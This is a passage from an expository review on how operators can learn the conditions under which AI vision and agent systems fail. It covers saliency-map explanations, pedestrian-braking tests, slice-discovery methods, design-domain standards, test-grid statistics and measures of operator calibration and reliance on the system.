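The size of the second term depends on how finely z describes the cases. If every image had its own z, each image's reliability would be either 1 or 0. The total variance would be 95.2 × 4.8, or about 457 squared percentage points, and the two categories would account for only 13 per cent of it. Much of the rest would come from isolated errors that no operator could learn to expect. A large second term therefore shows that the categories don't capture all the variation in reliability, but it doesn't show that operators could learn to predict the remainder.

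### A pedestrian's clothing and a camera's pixels

The mismatch also affects explanations of single errors. Druce and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothing. But the system's input consists of pixels, with no separate variable for clothing.

An engineer might test the explanation by brightening the coat's pixels until the system finds the pedestrian. That result would not show that a brighter coat would have had the same effect. A real coat has folds and shadows, it looks different under each lamp, and the camera may adjust its exposure in response. The edited image may be one that no camera would produce, and training gives little assurance about a network's output on such an image. The darkened photographs in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* have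 a similar limitation, since real dusk does not dim a street lamp and a coat by the same factor.

Atrey and colleagues use the term "distortion" for a change to the pixels that leaves the state of the scene unchanged. They distinguish distortions from changes to the scene itself, such as moving an object and letting the camera or game engine produce the new image. Only a change to the scene directly tests a claim about objects and events. It can still mislead if it alters more than the tester intended, for example if the tester swaps in a brighter coat that is also longer.

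Atrey and colleagues take their main example from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. People often say that trained Breakout agents aim at tunnels, the gaps through which the ball can reach the upper bricks. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, seemed to support this, because it highlighted the tunnel. The researchers then mirrored the wall of bricks, so that the same tunnel appeared on the other side. The highlighting did not follow the tunnel in the same way, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. The agent had responded to something about that part of the screen, and the concept of a tunnel came from the people explaining its behaviour.

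Such inferences were common. In a search of 90 papers, the team found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of them proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

The clothing example has a counterpart on real roads. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes tests of three cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. In each test, a dummy crossed in front of a car approaching at 25 miles per hour. The table shows how much two of the cars slowed, on average, with low-beam headlights. Lux is a unit of illumination, and 20 lux is the recommended level for US crosswalks.

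| Car and road lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, unlit | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Reflective strips on the limbs help human drivers recognise a moving person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a dummy wearing them. Brighter clothing helped the Honda at 10 lux, but at 20 lux the Mazda did much worse with white clothing than with black. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in all but one trial, so not all such systems have this weakness. IIHS does not know why the other two struggled. The cause may be their sensors rather than a trained network, but a driver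 faces the same difficulty either way.

Druce and colleagues' remedy was to build a second model whose inputs are things people can name. For the pedestrian, it might show how height, clothing colour and position affect detection. Even if the second model is accurate, someone still has to choose among explanations, because many different changes would have altered the result. In an example they borrow from philosophy, some flowers died that would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people count only the gardener's failure as the explanation. Druce and colleagues had no general method for making that choice automatically.

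### When a rough category is enough

An operator only needs to judge well when to rely on the system and when to rely on herself, and a rough category may be enough for that. Daylight and rain at dusk explain less than half of the variance in the detector's reliability, but an operator who knows them gets 2.0 of the 2.8 percentage points she could gain over relying on the detector everywhere.

She may also find an ordinary cue that goes with the hidden property. Suppose she can't see the reflections but guesses from the type of road surface, and that her guess is right in a share q of cases on both kinds of road. If she relies on the detector whenever she expects no reflections, the team's accuracy in rain at dusk is

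76 + 18q per cent.

When q is 0.9, this is 92.2 per cent, which achieves a little over half of the possible gain. If the cue is right less than 78 per cent of the time, she would do better to judge every scene in rain at dusk herself.

Such cues are plausible because visual and semantic features are inherently correlated in real-world scenes (Groen, Greene and colleagues, 2018, *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features*). Human categories can also isolate serious weaknesses. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) lists five subsets of the data, or slices, with error rates between 19 and 92 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent in the remaining data.

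This objection holds when the system is clearly better or clearly worse than the operator throughout a category, but not when the category contains many cases of both kinds, as rain at dusk does here. An operator can't tell from a category's average alone whether the category is uniform or mixed.

### Human concepts inside trained networks

Trained networks contain features that resemble human concepts, but these features don't necessarily remove the mismatch with human categories. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared human and network representations in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used 4.7 million human judgements in which a person saw three objects and picked the odd one out. For VGG-16, an image classifier that brain researchers often use, they found the two images closest together in its feature space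 and counted the third as the odd one out. They then identified the dimensions that best predicted each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network.

Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, such as "round", "green" or "related to food". But the human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, while more of the network's were visual or mixed. Overall, the human and network patterns of similarity correlated at 0.55.

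Even the dimensions that matched best could differ in detail. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal", but it was weak for some images of animals and strong for some images of cages and mesh. The usual inspection methods, heat maps and specially generated images, seemed to confirm the names people had given the dimensions. Only the comparison with human judgements showed where they diverged.

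A feature's name can suggest where to look for conditions that cause failure. But if a network's errors depended on its "animal" dimension, which also responds to cages, an operator who watched only for animals would miss errors involving cages. Mahner and colleagues studied which objects networks represent as similar, so they did not measure how often these mismatches cause errors.

### Training networks on human judgements

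*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision models capture similarities between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, better than broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background.

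Their method starts with a teacher model, whose features they adjusted to reproduce the same kind of odd-one-out judgements, including how uncertain people were about them. They used the teacher to sort a large collection of photographs into 500 clusters, then drew 10 million sets of three images, two from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher estimated how likely people would be to choose each possible pair as the match. The team then trained other vision models to reproduce these estimates.

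On sets of three images from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority human choice in 36 to 57 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 33. After the training, they matched it in 66 to 69 per cent. Individual people agreed with each other in 62 per cent. On the same sets, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times also rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

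The retrained models also did better when test images came from different subgroups than the training images. On a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. In the lizard example, images from the same human category moved closer together. This may well make a model's errors easier to describe in human terms, but Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test whether people could better predict those errors. The human judgements they used also concerned objects, and a network that groups lizards with other animals may still fail on a road that reflects lamps. They also do not think perfect agreement with human judgement is always desirable, since human judgement has flaws.

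Language seems to narrow the gap between networks and people somewhat, but not close it. CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, had a smaller visual bias in Mahner and colleagues' comparison but still had one. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two general-purpose image-and-text models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both roughly matched or slightly beat the better original vision models, but scored well below the retrained ones. Google has since released newer models, so these scores are only a guide to the effect of language as of 2025. The street-scoring model in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* also answered in ordinary terms such as greenery, yet six ordinary image measurements barely explained why its scores changed.

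*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) suggests that text records what people did or said but leaves out much of the thinking behind it, so a system trained on text can reproduce the results by different means and then fail in ways that seem alien. The paper proposes also training on data about human thought processes, such as eye movements and brain activity, so that people can better anticipate the failures. The effect of this research programme on operators is still unknown.

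### Learning the system's categories

People can also learn to recognise the machine's categories. Radiologists learn to see signs of disease in scans where untrained people see only grey shapes, and an operator might learn to see reflecting roads in the same way. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. They accept that a long description in existing words may always be possible, but a short word is easier to use and to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". A good new word is also general enough to use often and precise enough to be informative.

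Hewitt and colleagues' best evidence that people can learn unfamiliar machine concepts comes from chess. In a 2023 study, Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. These four were among the people best prepared to learn them, and Hewitt and colleagues stress that a learner can acquire only what lies just beyond her present understanding. The concepts also concerned good moves rather than the program's errors, so the result does not show that people can learn to predict when a machine will fail.

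In an experiment, Druce and colleagues gave people a helper agent for a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. They deliberately made it fail under conditions that no one would normally use to sort battles, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After receiving explanations, players often used the rule, and some positioned their own soldiers to draw enemies away from that quarter. Others understood correct explanations but rejected them because they thought a person would never fail like that.

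The rule was easier to learn than most real ones, because the experimenters had planted it and anyone could check it by counting on the map. If a condition exists only as a pattern in feature space, someone first has to find a sign of it that people can perceive in time. What people learn may also apply to only one version of one system. For example, someone who had learned how the Honda responds to white clothing would have been wrong about the Mazda.

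## Finding the conditions of failure and putting them into words

Someone has to estimate a system's performance function before operators can learn it. Developers can list conditions in advance and test the system in each one, but they will miss any condition that nobody thought to list. They can also collect the system's errors and work out what the failed cases have in common, though this only covers failures that have already turned up in the data.

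### Conditions stated in advance

For automated driving, the list starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". The British standards body BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this wording from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The conditions can concern the weather, place, time of day, road or traffic. The glossary page *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

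SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines terms but imposes no requirements. It excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, so it does not cover the pedestrian-braking systems that IIHS tested. *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the attributes from which a manufacturer can build a design domain.

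| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones; the road's type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface; junctions; permanent and temporary structures |
| Environment | Air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particles in the air, illumination, connectivity |
| Moving elements | Other road users; the vehicle itself |

A manufacturer can include an attribute in the design domain, exclude it or make it conditional, for instance by allowing rain by day but not at dusk. ISO distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, the real conditions the vehicle will meet where its owner deploys it. ISO concedes that no practical definition of the design domain will cover everything in the target operational domain, so the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its design domain.

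A design domain records the conditions in which the manufacturer intended the system to operate. It classifies conditions only as inside or outside the domain, without giving the system's reliability in either case, and it can't help drivers who don't know what it contains. The ISO standard does not cover basic test procedures for the attributes. Turning the list of attributes into a performance function requires measurement, and the obvious method is to test every combination of attributes.

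### The cost of a test grid

Suppose the developers of the obstacle detector choose ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, dusk and oncoming headlights. These make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or cells. The developers want to show for each cell, with 95 per cent confidence, that the detector is right at least 99 per cent of the time.

If its reliability in a cell were below 99 per cent, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be below 0.99ⁿ. The developers therefore need enough error-free trials to push this chance down to 5 per cent:

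0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

Each cell needs 299 trials, so the 1,024 cells need 299 × 1,024 = 306,176 in all. The trials also have to be independent. Hundreds of consecutive frames from one drive past the same parked car provide little more evidence than a single trial.

A detector that was right 99.9 per cent of the time in every cell would still make at least one error, and so fail the test, in about 265 cells. A cell with one error needs 473 trials instead of 299. A detector just short of 99 per cent everywhere would pass in about 50 cells by chance. To be 95 per cent confident about all the cells at once, the developers would need 988 error-free trials in each, or about a million in total.

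An operator who only needs to know whether the detector beats her own 90 per cent needs much less evidence. Twenty-nine error-free trials in a cell are enough to show that it does, so the whole grid takes about 30,000 trials.

### What simulation and pooling assume

Simulation lets testers run many trials at low cost and produce rare combinations of conditions on demand. If each of the ten conditions occurred independently in a tenth of all driving, all ten would coincide in one case in ten billion, too rarely for any test fleet to collect enough examples. But the results are useful only if the simulator reproduces whatever the errors depend on. A simulator that draws rain without the reflections from a wet road would give the detector an excellent score in rain at dusk, because it would omit the cause of the errors. Running more trials would reduce the statistical uncertainty in that score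 without correcting it.

Pooling uses results from one cell to estimate reliability in another. The simplest version gives each condition a fixed effect on the odds of a correct answer, so developers estimate 11 numbers (one for the base case and one for each condition) instead of 1,024. This works if the conditions act separately. Suppose the detector is right in 99 per cent of cases in clear daylight, 98 per cent in rain by day and 98 per cent at dusk on a dry road. Rain and dusk each cut the odds from 99 to 1 to 49 to 1, so the pooled estimate for rain at dusk is about 24 to 1, or 96 per cent, but the true figure is 80 per cent. Developers can add a term for each of the 45 pairs of conditions, but then they need trials in which the paired conditions occur together.

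They can also test only 12 of the 1,024 cells, chosen so that, for any two conditions, each of the four combinations occurs in three cells. Running 100 trials in each of the 12 gives every such combination 300 trials and reduces the total from 306,000 to 1,200. The other 1,012 cells get no trials, so the tests may well miss a failure that needs five particular conditions at once.

None of this helps with a condition that is missing from the list. If the developers never thought of roads that reflect lamps, the grid will have a single figure for rain at dusk that averages reflective and non-reflective roads together, however many trials they run.

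### Starting from the errors

*Towards Transparent Systems*, by Aayush Bansal, Ali Farhadi and Devi Parikh (2014), was an early attempt to work backwards from errors. They described each image by attributes that people can name, such as whether a face was blurred or turned away from the camera, and grouped the misclassified images by those attributes. The resulting "specification sheet" listed the conditions in which the system would probably fail. The method required someone to choose the attributes beforehand.

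Later methods, known as slice discovery, first find groups of inputs on which a model fails and then describe those groups in words. The standard medical example is models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many of the training images show one, and some models learned to look for the drain. These models miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated. Hospital records may not mention the drain, so researchers can't rely on them to sort the images.

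In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) proposed a three-step method that needs only the images, the correct labels and the system's answers.

1. **Embed.** A network trained on images and their captions converts each image into a point in a feature space. For photographs this network is CLIP. It places pictures and texts in the same space, so a photograph of a wet road lies near the words "wet road".
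2. **Slice.** A statistical model sorts the points into groups that look alike and fail alike.
3. **Describe.** The software searches a large stock of phrases for the one that best fits each group.

In the second step, let z be an image's point, y its correct label and ŷ the system's answer. The degree to which the image belongs to slice j is proportional to

P(S_j) · P(z | S_j) · P(y | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ | S_j)^γ.

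The first factor is the slice's share of all images. The second is a bell-shaped distribution around the slice's centre, which favours images that resemble one another. The last two favour images with the same correct label and the same answer from the model, and the number γ sets how much weight these two factors get. The software starts with rough slices, calculates how strongly each image belongs to each slice, refits the slices to those memberships, and repeats the last two steps.

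Suppose an image of a missed obstacle is equally close in appearance to two slices of equal size. In slice A, 90 per cent of the images contain an obstacle and the detector labels 90 per cent "clear". In slice B, both figures are 50 per cent. If γ is 0, only appearance counts and the image belongs equally to both slices. If γ is 1, the image belongs 76 per cent to A, since 0.81/(0.81 + 0.25) = 0.76. If γ is 2, it belongs 91 per cent to A. A high γ groups errors of the same kind, even if the images look less alike.

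For the third step, the software averages the points in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a slice of missed obstacles might simply be "obstacle". It then returns the phrase t whose own point z_t gives the highest value of

z_t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class).

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 tasks, each with a known slice on which the model made errors. Domino found the slice in 36 per cent of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23 per cent. For photographs, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of slice. The researchers warn that such a tool can give developers a false sense of security, because the slices it misses may include serious failures.

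The test also favored Domino because the known slices came from existing labels, so all of them were human categories. For photographs and trained models, grouping images in CLIP's space scored nearly 15 percentage points higher on the main measure than grouping them in the tested model's own feature space. That is a good reason to use CLIP when failures follow human categories. But if the failures share a pattern that captions never mention, CLIP may scatter the failed images across its space, and Domino would then find no slice to describe.

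### Language models that propose the conditions

Newer methods start by describing possible conditions of failure. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, built at Apple for detectors. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists conditions that might cause trouble, such as "bicycle at night". It also derives possible conditions from details that recur in the captions of a sample of the images. A vision-language model then checks whether each condition applies to each object. The method uses the softmax formula to convert the model's scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1.

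The last step tests whether errors become more frequent as this number rises. The software sorts the objects that score above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line rises by more than 2 percentage points of error for every 0.1 of score. The hypothesis about dumpsters that look like trucks passed. The one about very distant cars failed because the errors showed no consistent trend, and there were too few cars behind trees to decide on that one. A weakness of this rule is that the steepest line from many short windows can be steep by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring a statistically significant rank correlation, and the results were almost the same.

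To evaluate the method, three researchers defined 21 kinds of detector failure in a collection of over 12,000 images. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of 21 more in a related task. On average, 73 per cent of the ten images the method ranked highest for each kind were correct, compared with 63 per cent for the best rival method. The team had removed all other errors from the data, which made the task easier than it would be on ordinary data.

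The hypotheses from general knowledge reached 62 per cent on their own, while those from the images reached only 21 per cent. Much of the method's success therefore came from failures that a language model can guess from a description of the task. A language model would be less likely to guess an arbitrary rule like the one Druce and colleagues planted in StarCraft II.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that a description from a second model has no direct connection to what happens inside the first, so it may misstate the cause of a failure. Their alternative requires a network that first predicts concepts people can name, then derives its answer from those alone. A skin-cancer model of this kind might predict "dark skin" and "asymmetry" before it predicts "melanoma". Developers can switch one concept on or off and see how the answer changes, to find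 which concepts drive the errors. The software then groups the failed cases by those concepts. This ties the explanation to the model's own calculation, but it only works for systems built this way, with a concept list fixed before training, so it can't explain the failures of a detector already on the road.

### What people conclude from a slice

A slice helps an operator only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs, with the model's errors marked, and described a group of images on which the model did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

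The researchers then checked each description on new images that fitted it. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
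| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Only Domino beat the random errors by a statistically significant margin. Its 73 per cent here counts any real weakness, so it is not comparable with the 36 per cent in its developers' own test, which measured whether Domino recovered one particular slice.

How well a description fitted the photographs was almost unrelated to whether it was true, with a correlation below 0.1. Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, only 60 per cent of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms cause this because they select for errors. Suppose the detector processes 1,000 scenes at dusk on dry roads and gets 98 per cent of them right. A slice made up of the 20 errors would contain only similar pictures that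 the detector got wrong, and a sensible person looking at them would conclude that it fails at dusk on dry roads.

People also interpret the same slice differently. Three students described each slice, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms. For 30 per cent, each student described a different group. The sample was small and the students knew machine learning, so operators might do better or worse. But anyone can use the remedy that Johnson and colleagues propose, which is to look for cases that fit the description and that the system got right. In the example, there were 980 such scenes, and looking for them would have corrected the mistake.

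### Agents that act over time

An agent makes a long series of decisions, and its failure may result from a situation many steps earlier. The condition behind the failure is therefore often a feature of the starting position or of a turning point along the way. In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) used a small game on an eight-by-eight grid, in which an agent collects fuel and has to reach a goal before a pursuer catches it. They described each position by 132 readable features, such as whether the goal is closer to the agent than to the pursuer, and trained a decision tree to predict success or failure from the starting position.

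A decision tree is a series of questions, and each path through it is a condition in plain terms. The training procedure picks the question that most reduces the mixture of outcomes in the resulting groups. For two outcomes, a common measure of this mixture is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of successes. It is 0 when every case in a group has the same outcome.

The tree predicted 87 per cent of outcomes correctly, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, was only 66 per cent. It must therefore have recognised only 32 to 45 per cent of the cases with the rarer outcome. If failures were the rarer outcome, the tree would not have warned an operator of most of them.

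Acharya and colleagues also tested simulation by training a second tree on games generated by a network that had learned how the game works. This tree predicted the outcomes of real games with 86 per cent accuracy, almost as well as the first. However, among the trees that predicted the agent's strategy, those trained on simulated games ordered the conditions differently from those trained on real games. Similar accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a simulation has identified the same conditions.

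Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for conditions in the agent's internal signals. They computed five measures at every step of a game:

- value, the reward the agent expects from here on;
- goal conduciveness, how fast that expectation is rising or falling;
- incongruity, how far events depart from it;
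- confidence, how strongly the agent prefers some actions to others;
- riskiness, how much depends on choosing the right action.

Confidence, for example, is 1 − 2J, where J measures how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities over the possible actions. Confidence is −1 when all actions are equally likely and 1 when the agent is certain of one.

Their agent had to destroy an enemy base in StarCraft II battles. It succeeded in 36 per cent of 1,000 battles, lost all its units in 25 per cent and ran out of time in the rest. The team grouped the battles by how the five measures developed, without using the results, and examined seven groups. The groups differed in the type of soldier the agent started with. They also separated battles where it captured aircraft and used them to destroy the base from battles where it captured tanks and then wandered around. An operator could use both conditions,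 since the first is visible at the start and the second during play.

The researchers themselves still had to watch the battles and name the conditions, and they did not test whether operators could use the results. The measures also depend on the agent's own estimates, which for the Amidar agent were too high in the states where it failed.

### Short descriptions and accurate ones

Developers can choose the depth of a decision tree to balance accuracy against how much operators have to remember. A tree three questions deep gives at most eight rules of three conditions each, while one ten questions deep can give 1,024 rules, which is also the number of cells in the test grid.

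Describing failures in sentences instead of tags can make the list of descriptions both shorter and more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared their sentences with a method that combines up to three tags, such as "bicycle" and "occluded". The tags produced 3,666 slices, of which 36 per cent matched a real failure, and covered 71 per cent of the real failures. The sentences produced 102 slices, of which 74 per cent matched, and covered 90 per cent. The language model that wrote the hypotheses also judged the matches, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of sentences. Still, "bicycle partially occluded by a person" specifies what is blocking the bicycle, which the two tags leave out.

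The detector shows the same effect. Suppose a decision tree can split on rain at dusk or on roads that reflect lamps, and that such reflections occur only in rain at dusk. The first split reduces the Gini impurity by 0.012 and the second by 0.024, so the tree splits on reflections first. An operator who knows only this condition reaches 98.0 per cent with the detector, the same as with the longer rule "rain at dusk, on a road that reflects lamps". If the developers had left reflections off the feature list, the tree would have split on rain at dusk, and she would have reached 97.2 per cent.

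Even 102 good descriptions are too many for one person to remember, so somebody has to choose. Konforti and colleagues rank slices by how consistent the errors are and how alike the cases are, with a penalty for very small slices. That suits a developer who wants to repair the model. For an operator, the benefit of knowing about a condition is

p(c) · [h(c) − r(c)],

its share of cases times the margin by which she outperforms the system there. Reflecting roads make up 10 per cent of the detector's cases, and her margin is 90 − 62 = 28 points, so knowing about them is worth 2.8 percentage points. A condition in which the detector is right only 10 per cent of the time, but which occurs once in a thousand cases, is worth 0.08. The formula counts all errors as equally costly, and a rare condition that leads to deaths belongs on the list anyway. It also requires an estimate of the operator's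 own reliability, which slice discovery does not supply. Mozannar and colleagues take account of the person in a method for teaching operators, which looks for regions where people's reliance on the system most needs correcting.

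## Measuring an operator's model and the calibration of trust

A manufacturer that has told operators when its obstacle detector fails needs to know whether they have learned this. Researchers can check with four measures, which sometimes give conflicting results.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it |
|---|---|
| Predicted success | Operators estimate how likely the system is to be right in given cases |
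| Rated trust | Operators answer a questionnaire about their attitude to the system |
| Observed reliance | Researchers record when operators let the system decide |
| Joint result | Researchers count the correct final decisions of operator and system together |

Only the predictions measure an operator's version of the performance function directly. Rated trust may reflect her general attitude to machines, reliance depends partly on her confidence in her own judgement, and the joint result depends on how good that judgement is. Ratings and behaviour are also only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

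### Scoring an operator's beliefs

Let b(c) be the reliability that an operator expects in condition c. Her calibration error is the average gap between expected and true reliability, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

E = Σ p(c) · |b(c) − r(c)|.

Resolution concerns how far her expectations vary with true reliability. One way to express it is as a slope,

S = Σ p(c) · [b(c) − b̄] · [r(c) − r̄] / Σ p(c) · [r(c) − r̄]²,

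where b̄ and r̄ are the averages over all cases. The slope is 0 if she expects the same reliability everywhere and 1 if her expectations rise and fall point for point with the truth. It is negative if she mixes up the good and bad conditions.

An operator who expects 95.2 per cent everywhere is right on average, but her calibration error is

0.80 × |95.2 − 99| + 0.20 × |95.2 − 80| = 6.1 percentage points.

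An operator who expects 99 per cent in daylight and 80 per cent in rain at dusk has no error. The table compares this operator with two others from the opening example.

| Expected in daylight | Expected in rain at dusk | Average expectation | Calibration error | Resolution | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 6.1 points | 0 | 95.2% |
| 99% | 80% | 95.2% | 0 | 1 | 97.2% |
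| 79% | 60% | 75.2% | 20 points | 1 | 90.0% |
| 95% | 85% | 93.0% | 4.2 points | 0.53 | 97.2% |

To distinguish an operator with no resolution from one with perfect knowledge, researchers have to ask for a probability, or a number of successes out of ten, in each condition. If they asked only how often the detector is right overall, both operators would correctly answer 95.2 per cent. Yes-or-no predictions would not separate them either, because the detector is right more often than not in both conditions, so both operators should predict success every time.

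Researchers also need a good estimate of the detector's true reliability. If they tested it on only 20 scenes in rain at dusk, its measured reliability there would have a standard error of about 9 points, which is larger than the 6.1-point error they might be trying to detect. The calibration error also depends on how they divide the conditions. If they separate roads that reflect lamps from roads that don't, an operator who expects 80 per cent reliability in all rain at dusk is off by 18 points on both, and her calibration error rises from 0 to 3.6 points.

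### Inferring beliefs from estimated scores

An operator who expects the detector to do badly on a set of scenes may think the detector is poor or the scenes are hard. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) separated these beliefs with item response theory, a statistical method that educational researchers use to estimate both students' abilities and the difficulty of test questions from the same scores.

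They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the participants estimated their own score and that of another agent, either a person or an AI system. They earned a bonus for accurate estimates of the other agent's score, and two-thirds of them saw the true scores after each set. The model of these estimates is

x_ij = f(a_i − d_j).

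Here x_ij is the score that participant i expects the agent to get on set j, a_i is the ability she attributes to the agent, and d_j is how difficult she thinks the set is for it. The function f turns the difference between a_i and d_j into a score from 0 to 12, with some random variation. Researchers see only the estimated scores and infer the abilities and difficulties that fit them best.

Kelly and colleagues examined whether people thought the AI was better at some topics than others. They fitted one model with a single ability and another with a separate ability for each topic, and tested how well each predicted the participants' last four estimates. For AI agents, the model with separate abilities gave the actual estimates a typical probability of 18 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the single-ability model and 8 per cent for random guessing.

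People noticed differences between topics but underestimated them. Even after repeated feedback, their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the agent's overall average, particularly when the agent was an AI. They also expected an AI's abilities to be more closely related across topics than another person's, although the true patterns were similar. If each topic counts as a condition, their estimates had low resolution. This evidence comes from a single trivia task, but the topics were easy to recognise, so the participants' difficulty was not in distinguishing them.

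The participants also misjudged themselves. On average they outscored the weaker agents by about 3 questions out of 12, yet after all 16 sets they expected similar scores from themselves and those agents. A person who underestimates herself may rely on a system that performs worse than she does, even if she judges the system accurately.

### When an operator should rely on the system

If every error costs the same and judging a case takes no effort, an operator should rely on the system when its reliability in the present condition exceeds her own:

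r(c) > h(c).

With unequal costs, she should rely on it when

[1 − r(c)] · L_s < [1 − h(c)] · L_h + k,

where L_s is the average cost of one of the system's errors, L_h the average cost of one of hers, and k the cost of judging the case herself. For example, the detector's errors in daylight might all be missed obstacles, with a cost of 20, and hers might all be false alarms, with a cost of 1. If k is 0, relying on the detector costs 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 per scene and judging costs 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. She should then judge daylight scenes herself, although the detector is right 99 per cent of the time.

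Operators over-rely on the system when they rely on it where this rule favours the operator, and under-rely when they override or ignore it where the rule favours the system. Following the rule condition by condition is useful only if the system's errors have a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if the errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always use whichever party is better on average.

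Many experiments instead define the terms by outcome, so that over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. By this standard, even an operator who follows the best policy based on the two conditions does both. If she relies on the detector only in daylight, the team still makes 28 errors in every thousand cases. Because there are only two possible answers, each error means she either accepted a false report or rejected a true one. Eight of the 28 are daylight errors that she had no reason to expect from what she knew about the conditions.

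### Counting who relied on whom

When an operator and a system give the same answer, an observer can't tell whether she relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people make a decision, show them the system's advice and let them revise their answer. They count only the cases where the initial decision and the advice differed, and compute two shares:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right;

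relative self-reliance = correct decisions kept / cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both measures alongside the switch fraction, the share of all disagreements in which the person adopts the advice.

We can apply them to the detector by assuming that the operator judges every scene before seeing the detector's report and that, within each condition, her errors are independent of the detector's. She and the detector would then disagree in about 138 of every thousand scenes, 86 in daylight and 52 in rain at dusk. Her results depend on how she settles these disagreements.

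| When the operator follows the detector | Switch fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in daylight | 62% | 83% | 83% | 97.2% |
| In a random 62% of disagreements | 62% | 62% | 38% | 93.2% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90.0% |

An operator who follows the detector only in daylight and one who follows it at random have the same switch fraction, although their accuracy differs by 4 points. An operator can also get a perfect score for relative AI reliance by always following the detector, or for relative self-reliance by never following it, so researchers need to report both measures.

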